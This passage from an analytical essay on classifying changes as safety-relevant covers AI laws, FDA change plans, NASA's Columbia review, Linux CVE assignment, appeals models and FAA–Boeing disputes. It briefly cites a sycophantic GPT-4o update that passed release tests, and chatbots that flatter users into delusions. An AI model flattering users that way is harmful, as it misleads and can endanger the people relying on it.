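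A developer must still follow its framework once it is public, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a promise to report "significant" changes would be harder to enforce than a precise rule, such as a new report whenever a model's score on a named test rises by five points. Smaller developers of such models must publish reports too, but they don't need a framework and may have no written criterion.

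Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports can reveal that a developer wrongly treated an update as minor, but only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. If auditors read the developer's decisions about updates it did not report, they could find mistakes that never caused an incident. But if they check only whether the developer followed its own framework, they will not discover that the framework's definition of a substantial modification was too narrow.

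### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes before it makes them. Congress gave the FDA express authority for this in December 2022. The manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts:

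- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

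Suppose the maker of the wristband heartbeat software, described earlier, expects to retrain its model every year to reduce false alarms. Its plan describes only this change. The protocol sets aside 2,000 recordings that the engineers may not use for training. Each new version must detect at least 97% of the irregular heartbeats in those recordings, both overall and in patients over 75, without raising more false alarms. The impact assessment discusses the main danger, that a model trained to raise fewer alarms will miss more real problems.

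If next year's version detects 98% and raises fewer false alarms, the company can release it under the plan. A version that detects 96% doesn't qualify, even if it raises fewer false alarms. A version that also looks for signs of sleep apnoea is outside the plan, so the company has to follow the FDA's ordinary rules.

When a manufacturer has a plan, the FDA has already agreed which changes are acceptable and what evidence would show that a change qualifies. The manufacturer then mostly has to establish facts, such as whether the score was above 97%, rather than judge the significance of each retraining itself, as it would have to without a plan.

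The manufacturer still has some discretion under the plan. Its staff run the tests and decide whether an update matches the description, and the FDA does not approve each result, though it can inspect the records later. Plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee and measure. A plan built on OpenAI's release tests would have allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The AI Act's exemption for changes foreseen in the first assessment is based on the same idea, but for most listed uses the provider approves its own plan, without the safeguard of the FDA's authorisation. A European provider that writes "we will update the model from time to time" might persuade itself that it has foreseen every change. An FDA reviewer could refuse that plan until it named the changes and the tests.

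### The prompt edit under European and American rules

The medical-advice company's edit would stop its assistant from repeating the advice to see a doctor. Whether any of these rules apply to the edit depends first on what the company says its assistant is for. The AI Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

In the first case, the company offers only general health information, neither European nor American regulators consider the assistant a medical device, and it has none of the uses listed in Annex III. The assistant is therefore not high-risk, and the prompt edit doesn't give it a new purpose. The company needs no new assessment in Europe and no submission in the United States, even if the edit removes a warning about chest pain. It has to rely on its own procedures, which the ordinary law of negligence and product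 liability gives it a reason to follow.

Now suppose that the company advertises the assistant as a way to find out whether symptoms need treatment, and that the assistant is a medical device requiring outside assessment in Europe. Suppose also that it went on the European market after August 2028, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply. The edit is a substantial modification if the company did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance. Whether it affects compliance may depend on the original risk file. If the file lists the advice to see a doctor as a safeguard against missed emergencies, removing that advice affects compliance with the rules on risk management. If the file doesn't list it as a safeguard, the product manager can more plausibly call the edit a change in tone. A careless first assessment would therefore make it easier for the company to avoid a second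 one. European medical device law may separately require the company to tell its notified body about the edit.

In the United States, if the FDA has cleared the same product through a 510(k), the company should answer "yes" to the flowchart's question about significant harm and submit a new 510(k), because losing the advice could delay treatment for a heart attack. A predetermined change control plan would let the company avoid the new submission only if it covered edits of this kind. The FDA might accept a plan for shortening answers if every new prompt had to pass a test made up of questions about emergencies. This edit would fail the test if the assistant stopped recommending urgent care for chest pain, and the product manager would have to rewrite it.

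The company makes the first decision under both systems, but the FDA's question is easier to get right because it is about harm to a patient, which the product manager can picture. The European question is about compliance with a set of legal requirements, so the manager would first have to work out which of them the deleted line had helped to meet.

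## Does one final authority reduce misclassification or concentrate it?

Giving one expert the last word on every classification should lead to fewer mistakes than leaving classification to product teams, as long as the expert classifies changes better than the teams do and sees every change. The remaining mistakes will tend to be of the same kind, though, and nobody else in the company will have the power to correct them. If the expert sees only the changes that teams refer, even more safety-relevant changes can go out as routine than if the teams had decided themselves.

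### The case for a last word

The most obvious argument for one final authority is that it gains more experience. In the earlier example, the medical-advice company made 200 prompt edits in a year, and 17 of them mattered for safety. If ten product teams each made 20 of those edits, a typical team would see only one or two of the 17, which is too few to learn from. A medical director who classified all 200 edits would see all 17.

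A single decider should also be more consistent. The NRC's regional inspectors may have disagreed about what was worth recording, and one national office would at least have applied one threshold. But the same person can judge the same case differently at different times, as Wunder and colleagues found with vulnerability scores, so a central decider still needs a file of past decisions to check new ones against.

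A final authority also saves time. If two engineers disagree about whether a security fix needs a full review, someone with the last word can settle it in an afternoon. If each engineer can instead appeal to a different manager, attackers can exploit the flaw while the argument continues.

Two further arguments for a single final authority are that a named person has to answer for mistakes, and that an organisation can shield that person from schedule pressure. Both featured heavily in the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.

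### Columbia and the power to call something an anomaly

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat shield. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and NASA's managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. Two flights before *Columbia*'s, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster rocket, and managers had cleared the next launch by restating earlier assessments.

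The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how responsibility for foam shedding moved between the orbiter and tank offices, and how sometimes nobody classed the shedding as an in-flight anomaly. NASA entered foam strikes in its main problem database only if someone had declared them anomalies, so the database understated how often they happened. A named person with a duty to classify every strike might have noticed the trend.

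However, the shuttle programme already had something close to a final authority. The programme controlled the schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and waivers, which allowed the shuttle to fly with parts that did not meet a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure would destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, told the House Committee on Science in September 2003 that the programme manager had so much authority that he could trade the schedule against safety upgrades (hearing record, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003).

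The Board recommended giving the final say to an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, be the "sole waiver-granting authority" and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would be part of NASA but outside the shuttle programme. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

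The authority was also to "decide what is and is not an anomalous event", so the Board intended it to classify problems as well as rule on them. An anomaly is an unexpected event rather than a planned change, but the power to classify anomalies has the same effect as the power to classify changes. With power over waivers alone, the authority would have ruled only on problems the programme had already recognised, and most foam strikes would never have reached it.

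The Board had some evidence that such separation works. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, where a technical authority outside the fleet sets the limits for operating reactors, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, independently verified that Air Force rockets were ready to launch. The Board credited it with helping to keep their failure rate at 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. Neither example isolates the effect of an independent authority, because the Navy also trains its staff intensively and encourages dissent, and Air Force rockets may have differed from commercial ones in other ways.

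### One blind spot, one target

Independence from the launch schedule might not have been enough to recognise the danger of the foam. Several outside expert panels with no launch date to meet had reviewed the shuttle programme, including the presidential commission on the 1986 *Challenger* accident, and Gehman acknowledged that all of them had missed the foam's significance. These panels studied the programme in general and nobody asked them to rule on each waiver, so the permanent authority the Board recommended would have had a better chance. But if its engineers had shared the common view of foam as a maintenance matter, their independence would have made no difference, and no one else could have declared a foam strike an anomaly.

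A sole decider is also a single target for pressure. The Board found one such post in NASA's existing safety organisation and called it "a single point of failure". The head of the shuttle safety division at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at the same time, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. A manager who wants a lower class has to persuade only one person when there is a sole authority, whereas with ten independent reviewers the manager has to persuade all ten or find a way to choose the reviewer.

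Direct funding would have given the proposed authority some protection, but NASA had let earlier protections lapse. After *Challenger*, the presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they oversaw. Gehman described a cycle in which NASA tightens its management after each disaster, then gradually loosens it under budget and schedule pressure. Sheila Widnall, another member of the Board, warned that permanent outside committees also lose their urgency over time.

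Besides its proposed authority, the Board separately recommended putting the whole shuttle safety organisation under NASA's headquarters safety office, with its own resources. One of the Navy programmes that the Board admired, which protects submarines against flooding, goes further. A programme manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs approval from both the body with final authority over technical requirements and the body that checks compliance, so neither body can relax a requirement by itself.

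### How NASA classifies software now

NASA's current software rules, which took effect in March 2022, also divide the authority (NASA, 2022). They sort software into six classes by purpose, with more requirements for higher classes. Class A covers software that runs crewed spacecraft, Class B covers software for uncrewed ones, and the lowest classes include research prototypes and office systems. The safety-critical designation is separate from the class. Software can qualify as safety-critical if, for example, it could contribute to a hazard or it detects or limits one.

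The project proposes the class, and technical authorities check it against the written definitions. These authorities are senior engineering and safety specialists with separate chains of command. Safety staff also decide for themselves whether the software is safety-critical. If they disagree with the project, the engineering and safety authorities work out the difference. Any disagreement left unresolved goes to a higher level.

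When more than one class seems to fit, NASA's software handbook requires the higher one, which settles many doubtful cases without a dispute. The Chief Engineer has the final say in disputes about the class definitions, but other officials have it on related questions. The head of safety and mission assurance, for instance, decides whether a project may depart from the requirement for independent verification of its software. If relief from a requirement would put people at risk, those people or their representative must formally agree.

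These rules classify whole pieces of software rather than individual edits, but a change in use can move software into another class. Suppose a laboratory writes a Class E program to explore an idea for landing a probe, and a project later wants to install it on the probe. Under the guidance in NASA's *SWE-021*, the project compares the work it has done with the work the higher class would have required from the start. It also reconsiders any waivers it received under the lower class. A technical authority approves the plan for closing the gaps. *SWE-021* recognises that software may have reached its new class without the tests that class requires. The medical-advice company would have the same problem if its general health chatbot gradually became a diagnostic tool.

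A final authority of this kind settles disagreements but does little to correct errors that everyone shares. If the project and both technical authorities agree on a class that is too low, the Chief Engineer has no dispute to decide.

### Does one person have to object, or two?

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed a similar problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways for an organisation to choose projects when the people who judge them make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one judge and then a second approve it. In a polyarchy, either judge can approve a project alone, so the second can still approve one that the first rejected.

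If each judge independently approves a particular project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is

hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose two judges work independently, and each approves a good project 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. A hierarchy, where both must approve, accepts 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. A polyarchy, where one approval is enough, accepts 96% of good projects but also 51% of bad ones. Which structure is better depends on what share of the projects are good, and on whether rejecting a good project does more harm than accepting a bad one.

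In change control, flagging a change as safety-relevant is the equivalent of approving a project. If either of two people can flag a change, few dangerous changes get through, but many harmless ones are flagged. Requiring both to flag it almost eliminates false alarms but lets more dangerous changes through. NASA considered a version of the first arrangement before the *Columbia* accident. In 2002 a task force suggested requiring three keys to certify a launch. NASA, its contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one, so any of them could stop a launch.

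Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 200 are safety-relevant. Its product teams miss 20% of the relevant changes and falsely flag 5% of the harmless ones. A central expert misses 10% and falsely flags 3%. These rates are invented, since no industry described earlier has a measured error rate. If either the team or the expert may flag a change, and their errors are independent, the company gets

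misses: 200 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 4

false alarms: 9,800 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.97) = 769

The table compares this with the alternatives, again assuming independent errors wherever two people classify the same change.

| Who classifies | Misses, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams alone | 40 | 490 |
| Expert alone | 20 | 294 |
| Either may flag | 4 | 769 |
| Both must flag | 56 | 15 |

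Replacing the teams with the expert halves the misses and reduces false alarms by 40%, which is a good argument for a central authority. But letting the teams keep their power to flag changes would cut the remaining misses by four-fifths, even though the teams are worse at the job. If the expert's decision is final even when a team has flagged a change, the company loses that benefit, because the expert can overrule a team that was right.

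The benefit depends on whether the teams' errors are independent of the expert's. If the teams miss every change that the expert misses, perhaps because the expert trained them or everyone works from the same flawed checklist, letting both flag changes still leaves 20 misses and adds 475 false alarms. At the medical-advice company's costs from earlier, £20,000 for a needless review and £2 million for a miss, those false alarms cost £9.5 million, as much as 4.75 misses. The teams' flags are therefore worth having if they catch at least five of the 20 changes that the expert would miss. They catch 16 if the errors are fully independent.

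It also matters which changes the expert sees. Reading all 10,000 at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, so a company may prefer to send the expert only the changes that teams have flagged. The teams would then refer 160 relevant changes and 490 harmless ones. The expert would correctly dismiss about 475 of the harmless changes but wrongly dismiss 16 of the relevant ones. Adding the 40 relevant changes that the teams failed to flag gives 56 misses, compared with 40 without the expert.

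An expert in this position would appear to perform very well. Most of the changes the teams referred were harmless, and about nine in ten of the changes the expert confirmed as safety-relevant did matter. But an authority that hears only referred cases can reduce false alarms without being able to catch a change that nobody referred. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar limitation when it rules on ambiguous cases.

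### The same average and a worse bad year

The rates in the last example are averages, so they don't show how misses cluster. Suppose 20 of a company's changes are safety-relevant for the same unfamiliar reason. For example, each might make a chatbot more agreeable, and agreeable chatbots encourage some users' delusions. Suppose also that each decider has a 10% chance of being unable to recognize this type of change, and that a decider who can't recognize it misses every case.

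If ten deciders handle two cases each, one of them will be blind on average, so the company expects to miss two cases. If one decider handles all 20, the expected number is also two:

ten deciders: 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2

one decider: 0.1 × 20 = 2

The single decider, however, misses all 20 one time in ten and none the rest of the time. With ten independent deciders, the chance of missing all 20 is one in ten billion, and the chance of missing eight or more is about 1.3%.

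The ten deciders are not always the safer choice. The chance that at least one of them is blind is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Spreading the decisions therefore makes at least one miss much more likely, but makes it very unlikely that every dangerous change is missed. If the harm grows faster than the number of misses, for instance because a hospital can cope with two faulty systems but not with 20, the company should prefer ten deciders. If a single miss could be catastrophic, as with a model that gives anyone instructions for a biological weapon, the company should prefer one decider, whose chance of missing anything is 10%. This is a serious argument for central control of the most dangerous changes, which is what the AI companies' safety frameworks provide.

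Having one decider also removes disagreements that people could learn from. When two teams classify similar changes differently, a colleague may ask why, and the answer may expose a blind spot. The large differences between the NRC's regions were a sign that something was wrong with the inspection results. A single national office with the same problem would have produced one unremarkable figure. If a single decider misses all 20 cases, the record looks the same as if there had been none.

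Ten deciders offer this protection only if they overlook different things. Ten teams that took the same course, or that use the same language model to classify their changes, may behave much like one decider.

### The Linux kernel takes control of its own labels

In February 2024, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, gave a small team authority to decide which bug fixes correct a security vulnerability. Those fixes receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Developers have normally released a fix before the team classifies it, so the classification doesn't determine how they review it. But many organisations install only the fixes that have numbers, so a fix without one may never reach their computers.

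Other organisations used to assign these CVE numbers, often "in inappropriate ways and for inappropriate reasons", according to *CVEs*, the Linux kernel project's official policy. They also missed many security-related fixes. In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, Jones (2024) admits to once being fairly content to install only numbered fixes, but now thinks this gave a false sense of security because it left out hundreds of them. This fits Wijayasekara and colleagues' finding that many kernel vulnerabilities first became public as ordinary bugs.

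The number of identifiers then rose sharply. The project had issued none of its own before 2024, and it published about 4,450 that year. Some of these were for older fixes, and by April 2025 the team had assigned about 2,300 numbers dated 2021 to 2023. This suggests that the old arrangement missed many vulnerabilities, at least by the new standard. But the project changed both the standard and who applied it at the same time, so it's unclear from the figures how much of the increase came from having a single authority. Several separate bodies told to be equally cautious might have assigned just as many.

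The standard is deliberately broad. The policy describes the team as "overly cautious", because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that is often not evident when someone fixes the bug. In March 2024, sigma star's *Thoughts on Linux CNA's Approach and the Resulting CVE Flood* reported concern that almost every non-trivial patch was getting a number. Jones, a member of the team, replied that it had assigned only 863 numbers to 16,514 changes, or about 5%. The low percentage doesn't settle the argument, because security staff at other organisations still have to deal with 863 notices.

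The team has little reason to worry about false alarms, because companies that run Linux have to deal with them. This gives it an incentive to over-classify, the opposite of Boeing's incentive with MCAS. The authority that the Columbia Board recommended might have over-classified too, since it would have had no responsibility for schedule or cost. For a spacecraft with a crew, that is probably the better mistake to make.

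The team also declines to grade how serious a vulnerability is. In *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026), the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman argues that only someone who knows how a particular system uses Linux can judge that. A flaw in USB code, for example, hardly matters on a remote server that nobody can physically reach. In February 2026 the team was issuing about 60 CVE numbers a week, and he estimated that only ten applied to a typical system. Most of the other 50 were classified correctly but are irrelevant to a given user. A central authority can decide whether a fix concerns security in general, but it doesn't know enough about each system to decide whether the fix matters there.

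### Three reviewers, one authority

Three core members of the authority review the fixes separately and vote. At first a fix needed all three votes to get a number automatically, and the team discussed fixes that got two. By 2026 two votes were enough. The members deliberately use different methods, which Jones hoped would make the results more robust. One reads each patch in an email program, another checks suggestions from language models, and the third searches for telltale words before reading.

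Voting can reduce both kinds of error if it works as intended. Suppose each of the three reviewers is only as good as the product teams in the earlier example, missing 20% of relevant changes and falsely flagging 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and two votes are enough, the combined rates are

misses: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

false alarms: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

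For the 10,000 changes, three ordinary reviewers using a two-vote rule would produce about 21 misses and 71 false alarms, compared with 20 misses and 294 false alarms for the single expert. However, all three would have to read every change. Requiring all three votes would raise the misses to 98. The kernel team's move to two votes therefore probably reduced its misses, although its real error rates are unknown.

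Voting can't correct a blind spot in the definition that all three members apply. The organisation behind the CVE catalogue defines a vulnerability, and the kernel team has to follow that definition. Kroah-Hartman reads it as excluding bugs that lose or corrupt data, though he thinks they should count. All such fixes therefore go without a number, and an organisation that installs only numbered fixes will miss every one of them. (In 2024 Jones included data corruption among the problems he looked for, so the members may not always have read the definition the same way.)

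The team also looks only at changes that developers have marked as bug fixes and copied into the stable versions of Linux, about 30 of the roughly 216 changes a day. Kroah-Hartman expects that if an important fix is missing, someone will eventually ask for it. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on someone noticing.

Anyone who thinks the team has missed a vulnerability can email it and ask for a number. Under the official policy, only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel can dispute a number that the team has assigned, because they know the code best. But they may also be reluctant to admit that their code had a security flaw. Jones and Kroah-Hartman both say that in practice the team considers objections from anyone. Engineers at SUSE, a company that sells a version of Linux, were especially helpful early on in finding duplicates and numbers that the team should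 not have assigned.

By April 2025 the team had rejected 164 of about 5,950 numbers (just under 3%). This is a minimum for over-classification by the team's own standard, because it counts only numbers that somebody questioned or the team itself reconsidered. However, some of the rejected numbers were duplicates, which are a different kind of error. Kroah-Hartman reports that rejections have become less common, partly because the team has improved and partly because the community has adjusted its expectations. The decline is weak evidence of better accuracy if people have stopped objecting.

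The policy also prevents outside bodies from acting as a check. It treats any number that an outside body assigns to a supported version of the kernel as invalid, and the team works to have it withdrawn. Outsiders can therefore only suggest a classification. This prevents carelessly assigned numbers, which were a problem before 2024. But when an outsider spots a vulnerability the team has overlooked, the outsider has to persuade the team before the fix gets a number.

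In 2026 AI tools began finding kernel bugs much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reported that vulnerabilities fixed per release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. In July the team published 432 CVE numbers in two days. ilsoftware.it's *432 falle nel kernel Linux in 24 ore?* (2026) explained that these were mostly for fixes developers had already released, so the total did not mean 432 new flaws had been discovered that week. Even so, Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, suggested that reviewing and patching each vulnerability separately was becoming impractical, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). One of his alternatives was to update every machine weekly.

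Kroah-Hartman also advises users to install every stable update, whether or not its fixes have numbers. An organisation that does this no longer depends on the team's classification, because it also installs any fixes the team has misclassified. Schaumann acknowledged that large organisations with long testing procedures would find weekly updates difficult. They still have to choose which fixes to install first, so they depend on the team to number the right ones.

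## What do appeals and audits add?

Someone who disputes a classification can appeal by asking another decision-maker to reconsider it. Auditors choose past classifications to examine without waiting for a complaint. Appeals take few resources and tend to concentrate on real mistakes, but they need someone who knows about the decision and has a reason to object, and there is seldom such a person when a change is classed as routine. Audits can cover those changes. A small audit finds few mistakes, but it can give a rough estimate of how many there are.

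### Designing an appeal

Suppose a nurse at the medical-advice company discovers that the product manager's prompt edit was labeled a change in tone when it went out, and thinks clinicians should have seen it first. Whether the nurse can get the decision changed depends on what the company's appeal procedure allows.

Many procedures let people appeal only decisions that go against them. The product manager could then contest an order to send the edit for review, but the nurse, who has lost nothing, could not contest a decision to skip the review. The company could instead let any employee appeal either kind of decision.

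It also matters who hears the appeal. If it returns to the medical director who made the decision, the director may simply repeat the decision. If it goes to the head of product, who wants the release, the nurse will probably lose. NASA's software disputes go to technical authorities with their own chains of command, which reduces this problem.

A deadline of 30 days from the decision would prevent an appeal by a nurse who heard about the edit after two months, so the period should run from the day the nurse found out. The nurse also needs to be able to add evidence, such as ten answers about chest pain that the assistant gave under the new prompt. If the person hearing the appeal reads only the original form, which describes the edit as a change in tone, the classification will look correct.

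Someone also has to decide whether the change waits during the appeal. Suppose an appeal takes 30 days, and the £2 million of harm from a missed review builds up evenly over a year, so that 30 days of it comes to about £164,000. If holding the edit back for a month costs £10,000, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the edit matters is above

10,000 / (10,000 + 164,000) = 5.7%

If a nurse who has read the new answers objects, the chance is probably well above that. But if even poorly supported objections stopped a release, any employee could block one for a month.

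### What the appellant knows

Legal systems usually let the losing side decide whether to appeal. The economist Shavell (1995) argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that this makes use of what losers know about the trial court's mistakes. The higher court hears only some cases, so appeals may reduce errors more cheaply than better trials would.

Suppose a developer would gain £100,000 by overturning a regulator's decision that its change needs a review. An appeal succeeds 80% of the time if the decision was wrong and 10% of the time if it was right. Before costs, the developer gains an average of £80,000 from appealing against a wrong decision and £10,000 from appealing against a right one. If an appeal costs £30,000, the developer will appeal only against wrong decisions. With enough money at stake, it would appeal against right ones too. If winning were worth £1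 million, even a 10% chance of success would be worth £100,000, which is more than the cost of the appeal.

Appeals can also prevent mistakes. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) describes them as "monitoring from below by an informed party". It models a decision-maker who prefers a wrong answer but knows that the loser will appeal if the decision is wrong enough to justify the cost. The decision-maker therefore stays just within that limit, and in the simplest version of the model nobody appeals. Random checks, by contrast, deter people only if someone carries them out.

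The same paper gives a condition for random checks to work. Suppose a manager gains G by deliberately misclassifying a change, an auditor checks it with probability p, and the manager pays a penalty k if caught. The manager does better by classifying the change correctly when

(1 − p)G < pk

If labelling an edit as routine is worth £100,000 to the manager and auditors check 5% of edits, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain, or £1.9 million, to deter mislabelling. A company is unlikely to impose that for one prompt edit, so audits at this rate are a weak deterrent on their own. Penalties also can't prevent honest mistakes by people who are already careful.

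Shavell's argument for appeals depends on the loser knowing about the decision. When a company classes a change as routine, the people who lose out may not know. The product manager got the answer they wanted, so they have no reason to appeal. A patient whose answer no longer mentions a doctor doesn't know that anyone edited the prompt, let alone how the company classified the edit. Colleagues such as the nurse are the most likely to know, but they gain nothing by winning and may annoy the people who set their pay. Shavell (2010) notes that an appellant's benefit from an appeal may differ from society's, and for the nurse the gap is extreme because almost all the benefit goes to patients.

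### Appeals to the FDA, the NRC and EASA

A manufacturer that disagrees with a significant FDA decision about its device, such as a refusal to clear it, has 30 days to ask a more senior official to review the decision. The FDA normally has to answer within 45 days, or within 30 days of a meeting if the manufacturer requests one. The senior official works from the existing file, and if the manufacturer has significant new evidence, the case goes back to the original reviewers. A new device stays off the market in the meantime.

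An FDA appeal is a quick and orderly way to challenge a refusal, but no one can appeal a manufacturer's letter to file, because the FDA has made no decision in that case.

NRC staff can object to a decision by filing a non-concurrence while it is still in draft, or a differing professional opinion once the agency has settled its position. Under the directive on differing professional opinions, NRC (2023), both employees and contractors can raise technical, legal and policy issues. Staff don't use these routes often. NRC charts show no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, across all the subjects the agency handles. That could mean that staff mostly agreed with the agency's decisions or that they were reluctant to object.

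NRC staff can argue for a stricter decision, unlike a manufacturer appealing to the FDA. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without it. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and one or more of its staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. A panel reviews such objections and reports to a senior manager.

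The panel may report too late to affect the outcome. An older NRC directive set a time frame of 120 days, with extensions for complex cases. At that pace, the reactor's 62 days would end before anyone ruled on the objection. The NRC has since revised its procedures to handle cases faster, as part of a drive to speed up licensing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*. Faster rulings would help in a case like Palo Verde, provided the reviewers still have time to investigate.

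EASA has a Board of Appeal whose members decide independently of the agency. A company has two months to appeal a decision EASA addressed to it, such as a refusal to certify a design. Other people can appeal only if the decision concerns them directly and individually, which would probably exclude a passenger worried about a design change. The decision stays in effect during the appeal unless EASA agrees to suspend it. The Board can use any of EASA's powers or send the case back to the agency, and the losing side can then go to the EU's courts.

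The Board is more independent than an FDA supervisor or an NRC manager, but it has the same gap as the FDA's procedure. If an approved design organisation classifies a change as minor under its own privilege, EASA has made no decision that anyone could appeal to the Board.

### Boeing's appeal and the specialists' objections

The Boeing 787 is made largely of carbon fibre, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing put copper foil on part of the wings to spread the current from a lightning strike and help prevent the fuel inside from igniting. In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary and left it off about 40 sets of wings before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversees Boeing formally rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the rejection on 1 March, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.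 One of the agency's specialists was still objecting in June.

FAA specialists had less success when they objected to the 737 MAX's rudder cable. Fragments from a failing engine could cut the cable, which helps to steer the aircraft. The FAA had warned Boeing in 1997 that fitting new engines to the 737 would require reviewing the problem again. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 the agency offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design.

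At least six specialists refused to agree, which led an oversight board and an expert panel to review the matter. In January 2017 the panel found that the proposed method did not meet the minimum level of safety, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, but this did not answer the panel's objection. The FAA certified the aircraft that March, although at least 18 of its officials had recommended against accepting the design.

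A third case concerned the 787's lithium batteries. An FAA engineer proposed enclosing them in steel, but managers left the decision to Boeing's certification unit, which rejected the idea. In January 2013, after fire and smoke from batteries on two aircraft, the FAA grounded the 787. It then required a steel container, as the engineer had proposed. This account comes from Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, whose evidence also appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

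Of the three cases, only the battery case shows that the specialists were right. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and both reports were written by Democratic committee staff, who were highly critical of the FAA. Still, Boeing won its appeal in a week, whereas a manager overruled the specialists after a panel and a board had sided with them. In an FAA survey, one employee complained that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

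In Shavell's 2006 model, who can appeal matters even when the people hearing appeals are fair. Suppose the right decision is 10 days of review, and an appeal is as burdensome to the developer as two days' delay. A regulator who would like to demand 20 days can demand only 12 without provoking an appeal. A regulator who would like to demand none can do so, because the developer won't object. If only the developer can appeal, the threat of appeal limits over-classification but not under-classification.

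Such appeals can also create new misses. In the earlier example, the central expert flagged 474 of 10,000 changes as safety-relevant, 180 correctly and 294 wrongly. Suppose the product teams appeal half of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones, and the appeal body decides 80% of cases correctly. It rightly lowers the class of about 118 harmless changes, but it also lowers the class of 18 relevant ones, which raises the number of misses from 20 to 38.

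If a needless review costs £20,000 and a miss costs £2 million, the company saves about £2.4 million and causes £36 million of harm. For the savings to cover the harm, the appeal body could wrongly downgrade at most about 1.3% of the safety-relevant changes it hears. The harm would be smaller if teams mostly contested false alarms, as we would expect from Shavell's argument about information, but teams under pressure to launch may contest everything.

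### The 2020 appeal rules

In December 2020 Congress gave FAA specialists a right of appeal alongside manufacturers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, an FAA employee who works on certification or the company that applied for the certificate can challenge the agency's findings about whether a design meets its requirements, if the challenger was directly involved in the disputed work.

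FAA staff hear the appeal first. A further appeal goes to managers and the Associate Administrator for Aviation Safety, who must give written reasons. If a company contacts a senior official privately about a pending appeal, the official must disclose this publicly when the decision comes out. Until 2028, the FAA must also send Congress a yearly summary of resolved appeals.

If these rules had applied to the copper foil, Boeing could still have appealed, but the specialists could then have appealed too and obtained written reasons. They might still have lost. The final decision stays within the FAA, whose managers rejected the advice on the rudder cable. The last appeal is to the head of the agency, who may refuse to hear it, and no court can review the result.

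The law also requires some checks that happen without an appeal. The FAA must assess a proposed aircraft system at several points during certification to see whether changes have made it novel or unusual. Manufacturers of large aircraft must disclose design changes that would materially alter the safety information they have already submitted, and a knowing violation can cost up to $1 million. If these rules had been in force in 2016, the FAA would have had a specific reason to reconsider MCAS when Boeing made it stronger, even if no employee had complained.

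But someone has to carry out the checks. A year after the law passed, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the FAA had missed several of the law's deadlines, including one for reviewing whether the agency had enough technical staff.

### How many mistakes each would find

Appeals by people who want a higher class would correct few of the central expert's 20 misses. Suppose someone able to object learns of 30% of them, half of those people object, and 80% of the objections succeed. The number corrected is

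20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4

About 18 misses would remain. The assumption that half would object may be too optimistic. In the FAA survey, 49% of respondents said they don't report safety concerns because nobody will address them, although 69% said they were comfortable reporting them. Only a quarter of the staff replied, so neither figure reliably represents the whole workforce.

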